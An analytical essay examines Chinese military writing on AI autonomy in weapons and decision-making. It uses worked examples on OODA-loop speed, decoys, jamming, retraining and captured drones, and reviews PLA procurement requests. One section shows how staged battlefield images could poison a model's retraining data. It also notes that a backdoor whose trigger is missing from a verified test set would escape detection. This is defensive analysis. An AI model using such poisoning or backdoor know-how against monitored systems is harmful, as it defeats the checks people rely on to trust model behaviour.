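Suppose a missile launcher stops for 12 minutes to fire and then drives away. The attackers need 3 minutes to find and identify it, 4 for an officer to review the evidence, 1 to assign a weapon and 5 for their missile to arrive. The missile lands after 13 minutes, when the launcher has already left. Without the review, it would land after 9 minutes and hit the launcher. But a missile that flew there in 3 minutes would also arrive in time, even with the review. The argument for removing the officer therefore works only if there is no easier way to save the time.

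By 2017, some PLA thinkers expected the pace of combat decisions to become too fast for human thinking to keep up, a point known as the singularity. Elsa Kania described their idea in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study from the American think tank CNAS. She thought the PLA might be less reluctant than other militaries to take people out of the loop, though she also found that it recognized the importance of people and machines working together. According to the NZ Herald, she acknowledged that much of her research was speculative.

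An April 2020 essay in PLA Daily declared that war had entered an era of "instant kills" (秒杀), in which a force destroys whatever it finds. It pointed out that electronic information travels round the OODA loop at the speed of light. Radio orders travelled just as fast in 1944, and the delay comes from people and machines working out what the information means.

Major General Zeng Haiqing used the same phrase in 2024. Wang and colleagues quote him as writing that intelligent combat systems can "see, understand, learn, and think". He expects cheap unmanned vehicles, drones and underwater craft to divide tasks among themselves and attack in numbers that overwhelm the defence. Zeng serves in a provincial military district, which mainly handles mobilization and reserves, so he probably does not command the weapons he describes.

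Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, gave a more concrete account in January 2025. They compare future strikes to an app that sends the nearest suitable driver to a customer. Nobody assigns a weapon in advance. Software receives a live list of targets, estimates what each available weapon could do to them, assigns tasks and ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". The passage that Wang and colleagues translate does not specify who puts targets on the list. This matters because the software would send its best weapon to a convincing decoy as readily as to a real target.

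Zeng, Gao and Chen base their arguments for autonomy on speed, precision or numbers. Wang and colleagues do not report any of them presenting autonomy as a response to attacks on AI.

### The figures of May 2021

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu give the most specific numbers for the speed argument in a PLA Daily essay of 18 May 2021. They write that the OODA loop shrank from about three days in 1991 to ten minutes in 2003, which would make it 432 times as fast.

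The paper cites no source for these figures, which probably measure different things. The three-day figure matches American air planning in the Gulf War, when planners spent about two days preparing a day's raids and crews flew them on the third. The ten-minute figure is closer to the time between spotting a single target and hitting it.

Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence for autonomy. American forces would have reached ten minutes with people making the decisions, before modern image-recognition models existed. Satellites, data links and aircraft already circling overhead probably saved most of the time, which in PLA terms was an achievement of informatization.

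Another essay on the same newspaper page, by Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao, suggests that a short cycle can achieve little against a hidden enemy. They write, also without a source, that the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in mountains and forests in 1999 and kept more than 80% of its strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. Li, Zhang and Cao put the OODA loop in that war at only about three hours. Lu and Liu recommend speed mainly as protection, saying that a force that has just attacked should scatter before the enemy can complete one OODA loop.

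Li, Zhang and Cao do not argue for autonomy either. In their title, they tell readers to guard against the new challenges of intelligentized operations. They predict that opponents will lure AI with false data and use algorithms against algorithms, and they warn that the more autonomous a machine is, the greater the potential risk. They treat vulnerability as a reason for caution and speed as one of the difficulties commanders will face.

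### When speed is worth the mistakes

Decoys change the calculation for the missile launcher. Suppose the enemy has ten launchers and some decoys, and the attackers have ten missiles that always hit their target if it is still there. Assume, generously, that the officers' four-minute review exposes every decoy. Without the review, the attackers choose targets at random.

| Enemy's launchers and decoys | Launchers destroyed with review | Launchers destroyed without review |
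|---|---|---|
| Launchers stay 12 minutes, 10 decoys | 0 | 5 |
| Launchers stay 12 minutes, 90 decoys | 0 | 1 |
| Launchers stay 20 minutes, 10 decoys | 10 | 5 |

The need for speed justifies autonomy only for some tasks. Against launchers that leave quickly, a machine that is wrong half the time still does better than an officer who always decides too late. Speed is even more valuable in defence, where a ship's crew may have less than two minutes to stop a low-flying missile. But the enemy can reduce the benefit by adding cheap decoys, and attackers gain nothing by skipping human review when the target is an airfield or a slow launcher.

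A slower opponent also has good reason to attack the information a fast machine relies on, because the machine will act on false data before anyone can correct it. Chang wants Taiwan's navy to use data pollution and lures partly for fear of falling behind the PLA's compressed OODA loop.

### Jamming

The jamming argument does start from vulnerability. Suppose an army sends 100 drones and jamming cuts 70 off from their operators. Suppose also that operators choose the right target 90% of the time, while a drone on its own does so 60% of the time, or 20% if the enemy has put out good decoys.

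| Rule when the link fails | Attacks on the right target | Attacks on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 27 | 3 |
| Continue alone | 69 | 31 |
| Continue alone, good decoys | 41 | 59 |

Even with the decoys, drones that continue alone make more useful attacks than drones that turn back, but they also make about twenty times as many wrong ones. A wrong attack in open country might only waste a drone on an inflatable gun, but in a busy port it might sink a ferry. An army that cares mainly about hitting the enemy will find the argument for continuing hard to reject. However, that argument justifies autonomy only after a link has failed, not removing an officer whose link still works.

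Chinese authors seldom make the argument in full. In 2021, Yang and Gao treated jamming as one of the main defences against drones and expected drones to become more independent, but they did not urge the PLA to remove operators for that reason. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng come closer, because they justify their network of independent nodes by pointing to vulnerability, though more to the loss of a headquarters than to deception.

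Many PLA researchers are trying to keep communication links working. The articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed include work on choosing anti-jamming measures automatically and on reducing the effect of disrupted communications. Zhou Xiaoli of the National University of Defense Technology calls the battlefield information network the foundation of the kill chain. Wang and colleagues suggest that autonomy could reduce the need for constant data transmission, but they describe this only as a trend to watch.

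One recent proposal would make commanders depend even more on communications. Sun Bolin, a major general born in 1936 who worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, sets it out in an automation journal article, *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* (Sun, 2026). Large models need too much space and power for a mobile command post, so he would run them in distant data centres. Machines would take over much of the staff's work, leaving only a few key people at the command post. If an enemy jammed the connection, those people would lose the model and have no staff to take over its work.

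### Retraining faster than the enemy can adapt

The argument for speed is that the side that adapts faster will win. Suppose an enemy changes its decoys every seven days, and an army needs five days to photograph them, label the images, retrain its model, test it and send it to the troops. The model then works against the current decoys for only two days in seven. Cutting the process to one day would raise that to six days, until the enemy began changing its decoys every day.

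Chinese work contains parts of this idea. A PLA Daily essay of 18 March 2021 describes an intelligent "cloud brain" that could learn the basics of planning fire missions from a small sample, then evolve quickly on its own as more data arrived. Wang and colleagues cite research on adapting models with small amounts of data, and Sun expects robots and drones to adjust their tactics in real time. These writers mostly want better plans or are trying to cope with a shortage of data. None of them presents fast learning in these texts as a way to escape an enemy's deception.

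Learning from the battlefield also gives the enemy a chance to teach the model something false. Anything that helps a model learn faster from new data tends to make it easier to poison. Suppose the army retrains its model on 1,000 images from the past day, and the enemy staged 200 of them, a fifth of the data. If the army mixes the new images with 19,000 older ones that it has verified, the staged images make up only 1%, but the 800 genuine new images make up only 4%, so the model will be slower to learn what the new decoys look like.

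Most of the army's time savings might come from skipping label checks and final tests, the steps most likely to catch poisoning. The army could keep a locked set of verified images and reject any update that did worse on them. This would stop crude poisoning, but it would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the set or show whether the model recognized decoys that first appeared the day before.

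Fast retraining does not require autonomous weapons, because engineers could update a model every night while officers continued to approve every shot. The argument supports autonomy only if a weapon has to learn during its mission, and China's 2022 paper to the UN lists self-learning beyond human expectations as one of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon.

### Making up for weak officers

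According to Wang and colleagues, the PLA's "five incapables" include being unable to understand what higher authorities intend or to deploy forces, as well as the problems of independent judgement described earlier. If officers lack these skills, a machine might do better.

Foreign analysts state this argument more openly than PLA authors do. In the summary of its procurement study, CSET writes that the PLA views decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. CSET is more cautious in the study's conclusions, writing that the PLA "may be" especially interested in such systems for this reason. Wang and colleagues list this as a possible future use. FPRI describes AI as a substitute for the combat experience the PLA lacks. Some of the PLA Daily articles Takagi studied reject the strongest version of the argument, saying that current AI cannot completely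 replace people in command.

The better the officers are, the less deception it takes to make them a better choice than a machine. Suppose a program makes the right decision 80% of the time in ordinary conditions and 40% of the time when the enemy deceives it. An officer who is right 60% of the time, deceived or not, is the better choice only if the enemy deceives the program in more than half of all cases. For an officer who is right 75% of the time, the threshold is one case in eight. Training officers and replacing them with AI are therefore competing solutions to the same problem.

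AI is also better suited to some of the five tasks than to others. Deploying forces involves matching many units to many places, which computers do well. Handling the unexpected is harder, because a trained model is least reliable when a situation differs from its training examples, and an enemy will try to create such situations. Wang and colleagues similarly thought that AI in late 2025 was well suited to finding and classifying targets, but lacked the reliable model of the physical and social world that tactical decisions often require. Newer systems may do better.

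Sun cites a rare performance figure, from an American experiment in which machine learning forecast ammunition needs with 74% accuracy, compared with 25% for the existing system. That is a large improvement, but in ammunition forecasting no opponent chooses the inputs to make the program fail.

A decision-support system leaves the final choice to an officer, so buying one does not remove weak officers from the process. Officers may even need more skill to use one, because an officer who cannot assess a situation independently has no good way to tell when the software's assessment is wrong.

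### What the PLA has tried to buy

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* is the best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI. It draws on more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. CSET found the requests using keywords and a language model, translated them with a language model, and reviewed a large subset by hand.

The study does not report what share of requests were for decision support, autonomy or any other task, because many requests involve several tasks or contain too little detail, so counts could mislead. It also leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. The study therefore cannot show whether the PLA puts more money into advising commanders or into machines that act alone.

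Chinese military requests for software show an interest in speed and coordination. The PLA asked for software to combine data from many sensors, recommend targets and plan operations. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a system that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with feedback while it runs.

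Several requests would help Chinese systems to resist interference or deception:

- algorithms to counteract enemy jamming
- four models for detecting deepfakes, with three datasets for testing them
- software to recognize camouflaged personnel
- technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter
- AI tools to find cyber backdoors, which are usually hidden ways into a network and differ from backdoors planted in a trained model

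The PLA also asked for tools to attack an opponent's information, including the deepfake generators mentioned earlier and a library of algorithms for interfering with communications. CSET describes no request for software to test a model against adversarial examples, to check training data for poisoning or to make an enemy's recognition model fail. The PLA may buy such tools through classified contracts or develop them at its own institutes, so this gap is only weak evidence that it neglects them.

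Many contracts were small and ran for only three to six months, which CSET takes as a sign of experiments and prototypes. A supplier with three months to deliver a targeting program has little time for the thousands of tests needed to show that the program rarely fails. The short deadlines could mean that the PLA puts speed first, or that it wants to discard bad ideas before spending much on them.

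Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld its references to them. A request also does not prove that a working system followed. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), the analyst Jacob Stokes said that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". Wang and colleagues, whose review ran to July 2025, found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop.

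A sign of progress came in January 2026, when Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones. If each of 200 drones reported a possible target every ten minutes, the operator would receive a report every three seconds on average. At that rate, a person could supervise the swarm but could not examine each target.

### What autonomy adds to the target list

A drone that operates autonomously is less exposed to jamming, but it has to carry a model, and the enemy may capture the drone and extract the model. Suppose each of 200 drones has a 2% chance of coming down in good enough condition for engineers to do this. The chance that at least one does is 98%. Any weakness the enemy found in the model would affect every drone carrying it. A model in a guarded data centre is much harder to steal, but a drone that has lost contact cannot use it.

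Removing people also removes their ability to question what a system is doing. An operator who sees a drone attack a wooden gun can warn the others within minutes. A swarm can do the same only if its links still work and its designers gave it a way to recognize that it has been fooled. Li, Zhang and Cao warned of this kind of danger in 2021, writing that the risks would be incalculable and hard to control if much of a war took place between unmanned systems.

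### Limits by task and by level of command

Chinese authors who favour autonomy usually keep a role for people, mostly at the higher levels. The March 2021 PLA Daily essay on precision strikes against command centres and other important targets is the most explicit. It says that people must decide whether, when and how to strike. AI can then plan the details and run the attack, with each weapon completing its own OODA loop. Depending on the circumstances, commanders could keep control of a weapon after launch or let it operate on its own.

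The essay justifies human decisions by the strategic importance of the targets, so it is unclear whether the same rule would apply to an ordinary lorry or gun. It also proposes strikes on the enemy's "machine brain", but does not cite the vulnerability of such brains as a reason to limit China's own.

Bassler and Noon found a similar division in the work of Chinese theorists, who expected autonomous systems gradually to replace fighters at the front while AI improved centralized decision-making. Li, Zhang and Cao classify weapons by how much they decide. "Rule-based" weapons follow fixed rules, "adaptive" ones pursue a commander's intent, and "deliberative" ones adjust the operation themselves within an overall concept. An army could use this scale to limit autonomy by task, but Li, Zhang and Cao do not say which tasks each type should have. Sun writes that future machines will sense, decide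 and strike on their own but that people still come first, and does not explain who would stop a machine that was making a mistake.

| Text | Main reason for faster or more autonomous machines | Use made of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily, April 2020 | Speed | None in this argument |
| PLA Daily, March 2021 | Speed, striking power and a more stable force | The enemy's "machine brain" is a target |
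| PLA Daily, May 2021 | None: the essay is a warning | A reason for caution |
| Zeng Haiqing, 2024 | Speed and large numbers of cheap weapons | None reported |
| Gao and Chen, 2025 | Speed and precision | None reported |
| Sun, 2026 | Too much information for commanders, and more flexible weapons | A reason to develop counter-AI operations |
| Zhang and Meng, 2026 | A force that survives the loss of a command node | A reason for independent nodes |

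Tong and Huang also use an argument about attack and defence to urge China to build intelligent forces faster. But an army could develop AI quickly and still require officers to approve its shots.

Dividing authority by level keeps major decisions with senior commanders, but a small mistake at the lowest level can still have large consequences. Suppose China's leaders approve attacks on Taiwanese warships but forbid attacks on American ones, reserving the decision about war with the United States for themselves. A drone that has lost contact then mistakes an American supply ship for a Taiwanese vessel and hits it. After that recognition error, the leaders have largely lost control over whether to go to war with the United States.

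A better rule would also depend on how easily an enemy could deceive the machine at a particular task and how much harm a mistake would do. Far out at sea, a ship's defences could fire on their own at fast incoming missiles, while a drone searching for ships in a crowded strait would need approval or have to turn back. None of the Chinese authors in the table sets the limits of autonomy this way.
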